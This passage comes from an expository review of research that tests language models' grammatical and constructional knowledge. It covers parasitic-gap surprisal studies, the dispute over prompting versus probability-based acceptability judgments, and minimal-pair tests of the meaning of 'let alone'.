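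"You" is also not strictly an error at that point. Wilcox and colleagues note that a sentence with a filler and no gap becomes unacceptable only when it ends, because a gap might still turn up. The sentence about Bob could continue "bother you about", with a gap at the end. Even a model that has fully learned the rule may therefore give "you" some probability.

The difference-in-differences shows more clearly what went wrong. Changing "that" to "who" made "soon" 0.36 bits less surprising, as it should, but it also made "you" 1.63 bits less surprising, when it should have made it more surprising. The sentence with "that" also contains the name "Jennifer", which could affect the later words, so even this measurement isn't clean.

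Over the full set of parasitic-gap items, GPT-2 passed 5.6% on direct preference and 68.8% on difference-in-differences. The other networks did worse. A model that ignored the filler would not be expected to score above 50% on the second measure, so GPT-2 is somewhat sensitive to it. But GPT-2 still fails almost a third of the items, even though this measure already adjusts for the difference between the words.

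### Two re-tests of GPT-2

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, argue that the original sentences were part of the problem. In "John's talking to", Lan and colleagues meant "John's" as a possessive, as in "John's talking to Mary annoyed me", but it can also be short for "John is". On that reading, "who John's talking to" could mean "the person John is talking to", and "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is nearly acceptable. Other items had unusually complicated subjects, such as "Bob's decision to dance with".

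They first removed the ambiguous items and then wrote new ones with the help of Google's Gemini 2.5. The new subjects had simple forms such as "the story about". A second study used 33 more items. These are GPT-2's scores on all four sets:

| Test set | Items | Direct preference | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Original without the ambiguous items | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
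| New items, first study | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| New items, second study | 33 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

The ambiguous sentences were harder for GPT-2, but removing them still left a direct-preference score of only 7%. The percentages imply that GPT-2 passed about 2% of the 2,304 removed items on direct preference and 58% on difference-in-differences.

Most of the improvement came with the new sentences, which changed the critical words as well as the structure. In the ten-item set, the word in the second position is a name such as "Anna", and names are usually much harder to predict than "you". In the 33-item set, that position can hold a whole phrase such as "the campaign", and the researchers summed the surprisals of all its words. Both changes make the unacceptable continuation more surprising, regardless of what the model has learned about parasitic gaps.

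The rise in direct preference from 5.6% to 51.5% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 has learned the construction. Pistotti and colleagues present the rise as a marked improvement, but they also say the 51.5% score offers no real insight into the model's abilities. The average preference for the gap in this set was 2.17 bits, which was not statistically significant.

The gain in difference-in-differences is harder to dismiss because that measure partly corrects for word choice. GPT-2 passed 29 of the 33 items, with an average difference of 5.17 bits. The eight passes out of ten in the smaller study fit the same pattern, though ten items are too few to estimate the true rate with much certainty. The simplest interpretation is that GPT-2 is more sensitive to fillers in these sentences than its results on the original items suggested. But the new items differ from the old ones in several ways,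 so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most.

### Comparing the same word after "who" and "that"

The second study also had a better design. For each item, Pistotti and colleagues created all eight combinations of filler, first gap and second gap, so they could change "who" to "that" and leave everything else alone. They dropped seven of the 40 items because a verb did not fit, as in "The audience believed who". They measured the wh-effect in four kinds of sentence. The table shows one item, with gaps marked by lines, and the average effect over all 33.

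| Sentence after "The investigators know who/that" | Words measured | Expected effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| the story about ___ is likely to damage ___ severely | severely | negative | −2.61 bits |
| the story about the politician is likely to damage ___ severely | severely | negative | −3.50 bits |
| the story about ___ is likely to damage the campaign severely | the campaign | no firm prediction | +1.32 bits |
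| the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign severely | the campaign | positive | +4.22 bits |

All four averages were statistically significant, and the three that had a predicted direction matched it. In the sentence with two gaps, "who" made "severely" 2.61 bits less surprising. A model that matched each filler with exactly one gap would have shown no effect there, because "who" would already have been matched with the gap after "about". Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how fillers and gaps go together.

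The averages also show, less favourably for GPT-2, that a gap in the subject roughly halves the influence of "who" on the model's expectation of a gap after "damage". This influence is the effect of "who" on "the campaign" minus its effect on "severely". It is 4.22 − (−3.50) = 7.72 bits with "the politician" in the subject and 1.32 − (−2.61) = 3.93 bits with a gap there. In English, the first gap should not weaken the influence at all, since a gap inside the subject is acceptable only if another one follows.

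GPT-2 may have learned the rule only in part, so that after the first gap it partly treats "who" as already accounted for. The comparison sentence could also explain the result. "The investigators know that the story about is likely to damage" is already ungrammatical before "damage", which may disturb the model's predictions from there on. Deciding between the two explanations would probably require experiments that intervene on the network's internal processing.

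A significant average does not mean that GPT-2 passed every item, either. The standard deviation of the effect across items follows from the average, the number of items and the reported t-statistic, a measure of how reliably the average differs from zero. For the sentence with two gaps it is

2.61 × √33 / 5.95 ≈ 2.5 bits.

If the effects followed a bell curve, about 15% of the items, or five of the 33, would have gone the wrong way. The estimate for "the story about ___ is likely to damage the campaign" is about 24%, or eight items. These estimates are rough. For GPT-2, the same method gives a failure rate of 11% on difference-in-differences, close to the actual 12%, but 40% on direct preference, where the actual rate was 48.5%.

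A deeper problem with using wh-effects to settle the dispute is that none of the four makes the crucial comparison. A parasitic gap needs a second gap, so that comparison is between "who the story about is likely to damage severely" and "who the story about is likely to damage the campaign severely". Direct preference compares these two sentences, but it has to compare different words, so the words' frequencies affect the result. The wh-effect avoids that problem by testing the more general question of whether a filler raises the expectation of a gap.

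The re-tests weaken the claim that GPT-2 fails on parasitic gaps, but they don't show that it has mastered them. They cover only one model and one kind of parasitic gap, and the other six networks may or may not also do better on the new items. The researchers checked the sentences themselves, so ratings from other English speakers would help show how clear the contrast is to people.

### What failure says about the training text

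Even a genuine failure could mean either that the text contains too little evidence for the rule or that the network is a poor learner. To separate these possibilities, Lan and colleagues retrained one of their networks on text with added examples of parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement, and its performance improved considerably. The network could therefore learn something of the pattern when given more examples, which supports the idea that ordinary text has too few. Lan and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, since a better learner might have learned the rule from the original text.

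Their argument treats networks as stand-ins for a good learner with no built-in grammar, and doesn't require them to resemble human minds. In 2025 the same group, joined by Imry Ziv, extended the idea. Johnsen (2025) explains in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* that the group rejects the view that a language model is itself a theory of human language, but accepts it as a tool for testing what a learner could get from its input. They think the help current models can give is quite limited.

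GPT-2's training text would take a child about 730 years to hear, so its success wouldn't show that a few years of speech would be enough. Lan and colleagues point out that failure would be more informative, but GPT-2's failure now looks less certain. The networks trained on child-sized amounts of speech remain the more relevant evidence for their argument. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note that these networks hardly beat chance on either construction. After reviewing this and similar work, they conclude that it hasn't proved either way whether children could learn syntax without a language-specific bias.

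### Uneven results on related rules

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested a wider range of rules with PoSH-Bench, which has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine contrasts, involving islands, yes-or-no questions, reflexive pronouns and the contraction "wanna". It shows whether networks learn related rules together, but it can't settle the argument about parasitic gaps because it contains none.

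They trained small transformers on text similar to what children hear and compared them with GPT-2. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the acceptable sentence was more probable, after adjusting for length:

| Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | 10 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the girl see that he likes? | What did the girl see whether he likes? | 93.7 | 84.9 | 93.2 |
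| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 73.5 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
| What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 37.4 | 65.4 | 94.8 |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 61.0 | 91.1 | 95.6 |
| The boy said the girl's dad likes himself. | The boy said the girl's dad likes herself. | 44.6 | 55.1 | 59.4 |

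The first three rows all involve islands, yet the smallest networks scored 93.7% on one and 37.4% on another. GPT-2 scored above 90% on all three, but its results on reflexive pronouns were still uneven. It scored 95.6% when the pronoun referred to "the girl" and 59.4% when it referred to "the girl's dad". A single average for islands or pronouns would have hidden these differences.

High scores here don't always mean that a network knows the rule. The sentences in the first row differ only in "that" and "whether", so a network could pass by favouring "see that" over "see whether" without learning anything about islands. The fall from 93.7% to 84.9% with more training text fits this explanation, since more evidence for a rule should not make a learner worse at it. A crossed design would help to separate this preference from knowledge of the rule.

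The "wanna" pairs raise a similar doubt. They contrast "When do you wanna laugh?" with "Who do you wanna laugh?". After training on 10 million words, the transformers scored 77.7%. A model that looked at no more than five words at a time scored 77.4%, so common word combinations could account for the transformers' result. GPT-2 scored 43.6%. Yang and colleagues suspect that models trained mainly on written text, where "wanna" is rare, fall back on associations between question words and verbs.

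OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine contrasts. However, Yang and colleagues prompted it to choose which of two sentences was grammatical instead of comparing the probabilities it gave them. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-2 therefore reflects a change of method as well as a better model.

Johnsen also questioned models directly, and did include parasitic gaps. The study asked models including GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model to rate each sentence in 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 was almost perfect on English parasitic gaps. On across-the-board movement, it matched the expected rating for 83% of English items but only 29% of Norwegian ones, where it was off by two points on average. Llama showed a similar difference between the languages.

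The contrast between the two constructions is striking because Lan and colleagues had found that networks failed on both. But Johnsen's models were larger, and prompting a model for a rating is a different measurement from taking the surprisal of one word. Despite the paper's title, Johnsen reports no new ratings from people. The expected rating was 5 if linguistic theory allows the sentence and 1 if it doesn't.

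That makes the answer key especially important, but it is unclear for one kind of sentence. "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" has an ordinary gap after "donate money to" and a pronoun where the parasitic gap could have been. Johnsen lists this type as ungrammatical when describing the method, but says when discussing the results that such sentences should generally count as well formed. Whether a model is right to give the sentence a 5 therefore depends on which standard is used.

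## Asking models whether a sentence is acceptable

Researchers who study commercial chat systems often have to ask the models for ratings, as Johnsen did, because most companies no longer release the probabilities behind the answers. The best-known study of this kind asked three OpenAI models to judge 80 English sentences and found that they usually answered "yes", whether or not the sentence was grammatical. A second group then measured probabilities for the same sentences and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

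### Eighty sentences, ten times each

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3, called davinci2 and davinci3 in the paper, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument about how to test them still applies to their successors.

The sentences covered eight phenomena: agreement with an attractor, pronouns such as "themselves", nested clauses, comparatives, superfluous pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, adjective order, and adverb order. Each phenomenon had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. One ungrammatical sentence is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman was ...", which lacks a verb such as "won" after "spokesman".

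The prompt was "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by the sentence. Each model received every sentence ten times, in random order, and gave 800 answers. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The other two can be calculated from them because exactly half of the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on grammatical sentences | Accuracy on ungrammatical sentences |
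|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 49% |
| davinci3 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 32% |

davinci3 scored little better than the 50% that a program would get by always answering "yes". Models that were more accurate on grammatical sentences were less accurate on ungrammatical ones, which suggests a bias towards "yes". The models beat chance on ungrammatical sentences for only one phenomenon, agreement with an attractor.

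Dentella and colleagues measured stability in two ways. An oscillation is an answer that differs from the model's previous answer to the same sentence. The deviation count is the number of times, out of ten, that a model gave its less frequent answer. Five "yes" answers followed by five "no" answers make one oscillation and five deviations, while strict alternation also makes five deviations but nine oscillations. The estimated chance of an oscillation was about 22%, and the average number of deviations was 1.84.

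Davinci2's answers on ungrammatical sentences were the least stable, with about 3.3 deviations. These answers were close to random, since ten tosses of a fair coin produce 3.77 deviations on average. Dentella and colleagues instead compare the result with the maximum of five and infer that the model still tended to prefer one answer.

Dentella and colleagues also suggest that such unstable answers may mean the models had no strategy for the task, but this doesn't follow, because random drawing alone can make answers change. A model that gave its preferred answer with a constant probability of 7/8 would oscillate in 2 × 7/8 × 1/8 = 22% of trials. But random drawing cannot explain the low accuracy. When they kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 75% to 85%, and accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell.

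For comparison, 80 native English speakers judged the same sentences, ten people for each phenomenon. They saw the same question and pressed C for correct or N for not correct. They did not differ significantly from the models in accuracy or stability on grammatical sentences, but they were much more accurate and more stable on ungrammatical ones. People also improved when the sentences were repeated, while the models as a group did not. This difference is less informative because people remember earlier trials, whereas a model can use them only if they are still in its input.

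### The same sentences as minimal pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether a model can interpret the term "grammatically correct". They paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the tested feature, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two.

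Both models were now at or near 100% on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was nested clauses, which people also found hard. Their judgments matched the answer key only 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

The probabilities also predicted how people judged individual sentences. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. But these figures pool grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so a model could produce much of the correlation just by ranking each pair correctly. The correlations are therefore only modest evidence that models make the same finer distinctions as people.

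Hu and colleagues then repeated the direct questions, this time giving the models the same instruction as people, to respond with C or N. The bias towards accepting sentences disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2, and both models stayed near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than the human participants.

Their last objection is to the answer key, which counts "themselves" as an error when it refers to one person, although many English speakers use it that way. Participants fell into two groups, one that followed the key and one that accepted all the sentences. Similarly, in 43% of judgements, participants accepted adverb orders that the key marks as wrong, such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work". Dentella and colleagues had attributed human errors mainly to factors such as tiredness and distraction, although they acknowledged some variation between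 speakers. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is real variation in what people accept.

### How an answer can differ from a probability

davinci3 was almost perfect on most of the pairs but close to chance when asked about acceptability. The following example uses a pair from Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, and invented numbers to show how one model can produce both results.

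| Sentence | Surprisal of the sentence | Chance of "yes" when asked if it is good English |
|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied. | 22 bits | 0.90 |
| Every child have studied. | 27 bits | 0.80 |

The first sentence is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as the second, so the model passes the minimal pair easily. When asked about each sentence separately, it answers "yes" 85% of the time. It is right 90% of the time on the first sentence and 20% on the second, for an average accuracy of 55%. These results are very close to davinci3's. The model would also look unstable, because its answer to the second sentence would often change between runs.

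The answers still contain information about grammar, because "yes" is more likely for the correct sentence. A researcher who can read the probability of "yes" can compare 0.90 for the correct sentence with 0.80 for the incorrect one and count the pair as passed. This comparison removes the bias towards "yes" without changing the model. Counting only the "yes" and "no" answers loses most of the information about grammar.

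Hu and Levy compared prompting with measuring sentence probabilities in six models of the GPT-3 era. Sentence probabilities were nearly always at least as accurate. Prompting worked better when the prompt presented both sentences and asked the model to choose the better one than when it presented one sentence at a time. The two methods also agreed less as the prompted task became less like word prediction. Even asking "What word is most likely to come next?" about "The keys to the cabinet" can change the probabilities of "is" and "are", although a model that carried out the request perfectly would leave them unchanged.

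Part of this result reverses in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 minimal pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by probability, and the rest did better when questioned. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, had argued that answering a question about grammar is an extra task, which smaller models handle poorly. Reading off probabilities helps those models as pencil and paper help people with nested sentences.

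The most important result for judging single items is that the two methods agree only weakly. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, even though both methods gave high accuracy. Suppose, for example, that each method scores a model at 90%. If the errors were unrelated, the methods would agree on 82% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%, and only about a third of the pairs failed under one method would also be failed under the other. Two researchers could therefore report the same accuracy for a model but list largely different pairs that it gets wrong.

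Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers draw on its own sentence probabilities. If so, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. This null result cannot rule out a weak connection, but it undermines the assumption that a prompted answer is a report of the model's own probabilities.

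### The rejoinder

In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) accuse their critics of a double standard, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models only had to rank two. To test the models on single sentences too, Leivada and colleagues looked for the surprisal threshold that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best threshold classified only 60% correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same accuracy as with the original questions. They repeated the analysis with 13 open models, on these sentences and on BLiMP, and found accuracies between 55% and 61%.

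These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem. Hu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can rank every pair correctly and still fail a threshold test. The 80 sentences are especially unsuited to such a test because they range from short ones, like the sentence about Gary, to long ones with two nested clauses. Dividing each sentence's score by its number of words did not help, but that doesn't remove differences in vocabulary and message. The complaint about unequal tasks is still fair, and the simplest remedy is to test people on the pairs as well.

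Leivada and colleagues also object to the word "human-like". They argue that a model that outperforms people, as GPT-4 did, is not behaving like them, and that one good result doesn't establish a general ability. They add that the sentences and the answer key were already online when GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 took the test, so these newer models could have learned from them. Hu and colleagues' reply does not address this possibility. It matters most for the disputed items, because a model that had learned the key would agree with it more often than native speakers do.

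Leivada and colleagues also found a smaller problem in the raw answers. One model had responded "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had counted the final letter as the answer "correct". They had left out responses with neither of the two answer letters. When Leivada and colleagues counted all such responses as wrong, people were more accurate than davinci2 and davinci3. But Hu and colleagues had already reported that both models were near chance, so the recoding changes little.

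Each side leaves some of the other's best evidence unanswered. The rejoinder does not discuss singular "themselves", the adverbs or people's poor results on nested clauses. It predicts that people would judge the same way whether they pressed a key or typed, which is plausible but doesn't explain why davinci3 lost its bias when the permitted answers changed. Hu and colleagues do not discuss the unstable answers. They also have no probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because OpenAI had stopped providing probabilities for most of its models. The same group's 2024 study of comprehension, and a 2026 reanalysis of it, move the dispute from grammar to meaning.

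### How much people agree

Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person can produce the same accuracy. Suppose half of a group always accepts singular "themselves" and the other half always rejects it. If the answer key marks it as an error, the group scores 50%, even though each person's answer never changes. A model that answers at random also scores 50%, but its answer changes in half of the trials. Measuring stability, as Dentella and colleagues did, separates the two cases, so their design is more useful here than one would expect from their own account of human error.

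A model also differs from an individual speaker because it learns from text by people with different dialects. If it accepts a sentence in half of its runs, it might be reflecting disagreement among speakers. Researchers could test this by comparing its rate of "yes" answers with the share of people who accept the sentence, but not by comparing its stability across runs with one person's.

As is normal practice, Dentella and colleagues excluded 14 people who failed any of ten simple checks, such as rejecting "Red is new door the". The human scores therefore come from people who were paying attention.

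Tang and Qu estimated how often one person's choices match other people's, using a sample of 348 BLiMP pairs. One person agreed with the majority of a separate group on 86.9% of pairs. The majority of three people agreed with that group's majority on 91.9%, and the majority of five on 93.4%. A model should therefore not need 100% to count as performing at a human level on these pairs, and a score of 87% does not suggest that it does worse than an individual.

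The right standard for judging a model depends on what researchers want to show. To show that it has learned a rule, they need sentences on which nearly everyone agrees, and they can expect few errors. To show that it resembles human speakers, they also need disputed sentences, and the model's judgments should reproduce the disagreement. The two standards conflict on nested clauses with a missing verb, because the rule excludes these sentences but people tend to accept them.

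### Judgements from newer models

Commercial models now do far better than they did in 2023. Tang and Qu asked three current models to choose the more natural sentence in each of the 348 pairs. In a separate test, the models rated each sentence on its own from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the result matched the human majority.

| Model | Choosing between the two sentences | Rating each sentence alone |
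|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 81.2% |

When choosing the more acceptable sentence in a pair, all three models matched the majority more often than a panel of five people did. Their scores were 5 to 13 points lower when they rated the sentences separately. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted a pair as wrong if both sentences received the same rating. Such ties can easily happen on a five-point scale.

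The models were less successful on the 19 pairs for which people did not support BLiMP's label. When asked to choose between the two sentences, they went against the label on only 9% to 20% of these pairs, while one person did so on 47%. People do well on this measure partly because they reject the label more often overall. The majority agreed with only 16% of one person's rejections. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the one in 2023, when the models missed errors. The newer models follow the textbook answer even where many speakers don't. BLiMP has been public since 2019, so its labels may also have been in their training data.

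*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) compares the methods in 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, using newly written material. Its 282 pairs concern stress, which Pasternak marked with capitals, bold type and similar devices. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both answers are good English, so a model has to take the question into account.

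All 17 models beat chance when Pasternak compared the probabilities of the answers. When he instead asked them which answer was better, small models scored lower but some larger ones scored much higher, and the largest Gemma 4 model reached 95.3%. Yes-or-no questions gave the weakest results overall, even though he scored them by comparing probabilities, as in the example about "Every child has studied".

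Pasternak suggests that models rarely use capitals or bold type for emphasis unprompted, which makes the probabilities of such sentences less reliable. When a model is asked a question about the sentence, the emphasis is already in the input. He tested this explanation by replacing the usual markers with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell more for sentence probabilities than for asking the model to choose between two sentences, and the number of cases in which choosing was significantly better rose from five to twelve. This supports his explanation, although stress is only one phenomenon. He compares probabilities to producing language and questions to understanding it, and sees the two methods as complementary.

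Repeated answers have also become more stable, at least in some tasks. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) collected five ratings for each "if" sentence and measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings differ only between sentences and not between repetitions. For acceptability, it was 0.75 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 0.92 in the 70-billion-parameter version, and 0.95 and 0.98 in two Qwen2.5 models. Ratings of "if" sentences are not directly comparable with yes-or-no answers about grammar, but these results make it unlikely that large fluctuations are unavoidable in language models.

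Evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, is mixed. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It could count the letters in "strawberry", but it failed to generalize basic rules of phrase structure and had trouble with some comparative sentences. A test of one small model can't justify a title that broad. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, is more favourable. His team asked Llama 3.1 and several versions of ChatGPT to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences. According to a university report by Pohl, he concludes that the most advanced models are beginning to be able to reflect on how language is organized.

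Writing out an explanation can cause errors. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked for a judgement typically begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, and often lose the grammatical feature in question. For example, a model that restates "Every child have studied" as "All the children studied" has removed the agreement error before judging it. Tang and Qu's prompts told the models not to explain their answers, so the models' high scores do not measure how well they would judge after writing out their reasoning.

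## Contrasts of meaning

A model can judge the form of a sentence correctly without having learned what that form means. For example, "let alone" normally needs a negative before it, so "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is fine and "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd. A model can learn this just by tracking which words occur near "let alone". But the phrase also implies that the second thing ranks higher than the first on some scale, in this case how hard it is to lift. To learn that, a model has to connect the order of the two nouns with what it has learned about rocks and lifting.

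In Construction Grammar, the basic unit of language is the construction, a pairing of form and meaning. Two studies from 2026 tested language models on one construction, "let alone", and their conclusions about freely downloadable models seem to conflict.

### Nine constructions in CxMP

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) presents about 43,000 items, each with a sentence that contains a construction and a statement about its meaning. One item starts with "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma." A model passes if it gives a higher probability to "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa" than to the same statement with the names exchanged. Both statements are grammatical and use the same words, and nothing about the names suggests who is harder to help, so only "let alone" determines the answer.

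A model could still get this item right by accident, for example because it tends to start with "Emma" or with the most recently mentioned name. Oba and Sugawara therefore also swap the names in the first sentence and replace "more difficult" with "easier". The table shows how two such shortcuts would perform on the four resulting items.

| First sentence | Correct statement | Always start with "Emma" | Always start with the last name |
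|---|---|---|---|
| He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa. | pass | pass |
| He can't help Emma, let alone Lisa. | Helping Lisa is more difficult than helping Emma. | fail | pass |
| He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Lisa is easier than helping Emma. | fail | fail |
| He can't help Emma, let alone Lisa. | Helping Emma is easier than helping Lisa. | pass | fail |

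Each shortcut scores 50% overall, but a researcher who used only the first item would mistake both for understanding. Oba and Sugawara looked for such shortcuts in published copies of two OLMo 2 models from different stages of training. The differences between matched versions of the items were small at first, then grew, and shrank again towards the end. Oba and Sugawara infer that the models first guessed, then relied on shortcuts, and only later used the meaning. The models reached about 80% on BLiMP early in training and then hardly improved, while their CxMP scores kept rising.

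The next table covers six of the nine constructions. The human figure is the share of items on which at least two of three people chose the intended statement. The last column describes the Pythia models, a family of ten ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Example | Correct statement | People | Pythia scores as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa. | 97% | rise substantially only in the larger models |
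| The harder you work, the stronger you become. Lisa works harder than Emma. | The one who becomes stronger is Lisa. | 100% | rise substantially only in the larger models |
| Lisa bought Emma a gift. | The one who received the gift is Emma. | 100% | rise from about 1.4 billion parameters |
| Lisa pushed Emma awake. | The one who became awake is Emma. | 99% | rise from about 1.4 billion parameters |
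| Tom pushed his way into the room. | He did so with effort. | 98% | fluctuate with no clear trend |
| Lisa kicked at the ball. | Whether the ball was affected is unclear. | 68% | show no clear rise |

Small models scored close to chance. The medium-sized GPT-2, for example, averaged 53.7% over all the constructions. Mid-sized models did very well on some constructions and very badly on others, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had trouble with a few. Training the Llama models to follow instructions improved their scores on sentences about who gave, moved or changed what, but lowered them on "let alone" and "the harder … the stronger".

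Some of the unevenness probably comes from the test items. After "pushed his way into the room", the correct statement always has "with effort" and never "without effort", so a model's general preference for one phrase could decide every item. If such preferences differ from model to model, that could explain why scores jump up and down with model size. For "kicked at the ball", people's answers were too divided for a low model score to mean much. People also found "let alone" harder than the 97% suggests. All three people agreed on only 66% of those items, so one person working alone was right at most 88% of the time.

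GPT-5 interpreted most constructions accurately, but this result is less independent than the others. A version of GPT-5 generated the sentences, and Oba and Sugawara discarded pairs that a language model labeled inconsistent. They also had to prompt GPT-5 to choose the more likely option, because they couldn't access its probabilities.

Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words of four constructions with invented ones to test how much the models depended on familiar vocabulary. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. The drop was smaller for the two constructions that keep a word such as "into" or "out of", which may help a model recognize the pattern. Much of the model's success with ordinary words therefore seems to depend on what those words mean.

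### Rocks instead of names

Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues are more optimistic in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026). They tested 36 models on "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", and found that some with only 400 million parameters had learned both the form and the meaning of these phrases.

Their items use adjectives that already form a scale. After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model should favour "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" over the same sentence with "harder". But a model that ignored "let alone" would probably favour it too, since tiny rocks are in fact easier to lift. Scivetti and colleagues therefore compare the result with a control sentence, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which has no such implication. With S for surprisal, they compute

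D = S(implausible statement) − S(plausible statement)

after each sentence. The model passes if D(let alone) > D(or), that is, if "let alone" strengthens its preference for the plausible statement. Like the difference-in-differences test for parasitic gaps, this can give a different verdict from a direct comparison. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | D after "or" | D after "let alone" | Direct comparison | Comparison with "or" |
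|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about rocks but ignores "let alone" | 5 bits | 5 bits | pass | fail |
| Responds to "let alone" but is wrong about rocks | −3 bits | −1 bit | fail | pass |
| Knows about rocks and responds to "let alone" | 5 bits | 8 bits | pass | pass |

The results show a wide gap between scores on form and scores on meaning. The last column gives the average score on tests of form, such as tests of the rule that these phrases need a negative. All scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50%.

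| Model | let alone | much less | not to mention | never mind | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 98.9 | 98.1 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Ettin encoder, 400 million | 92.0 | 91.8 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 90.0 |
| Ettin encoder, 1 billion | 65.6 | 94.4 | 57.4 | 70.1 | 91.9 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 79.9 | 87.4 | 69.2 | 84.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-2 large, 775 million | 74.0 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 50.5 | 99.1 |
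| Pythia, 410 million | 62.9 | 65.0 | 41.4 | 38.7 | 99.4 |

GPT-2 large made almost no errors of form but scored little better than chance on meaning. The larger Ettin encoder's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.4% when "not to mention" replaced "much less" in otherwise identical sentences, although both phrases put their nouns on a scale in the same way. The smaller Ettin encoder did well on both phrases, so larger models aren't always more consistent.

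Scivetti and colleagues suggest that Pythia learned "let alone" earliest because it is the most common and least ambiguous of the four. "Much less", for example, often has another use, as in "much less money". Frequency and ambiguity cannot explain why the larger Ettin encoder did far better on "much less".

Much of the apparent conflict with CxMP comes from the items and the scoring. Lisa and Emma have no natural order, so the model has to work out who is harder to help from "let alone" by itself. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used similarly arbitrary items, such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", and its model failed. Scivetti and colleagues argue that a model might know the phrase but find no scale for ranking the crates. Their scoring also gives credit for any shift in the right direction, while CxMP requires the model to prefer the right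 statement outright. The two studies agree that small models have learned less of the meaning than of the form. Scoring the sentences about Lisa and Emma against a control with "or" would separate the effect of the items from that of the scoring.

A model might also interpret "let alone" correctly only when the sentence agrees with common sense. Scivetti and colleagues tested this by reversing the adjectives. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. The largest Pythia model usually shifted towards that conclusion, though it was less accurate than on the sensible sentences. Two Ettin models relied more on plausibility, especially early in training. The claim that modest models understand these phrases is therefore safest for sentences that agree with common sense.

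### Opposites and negation

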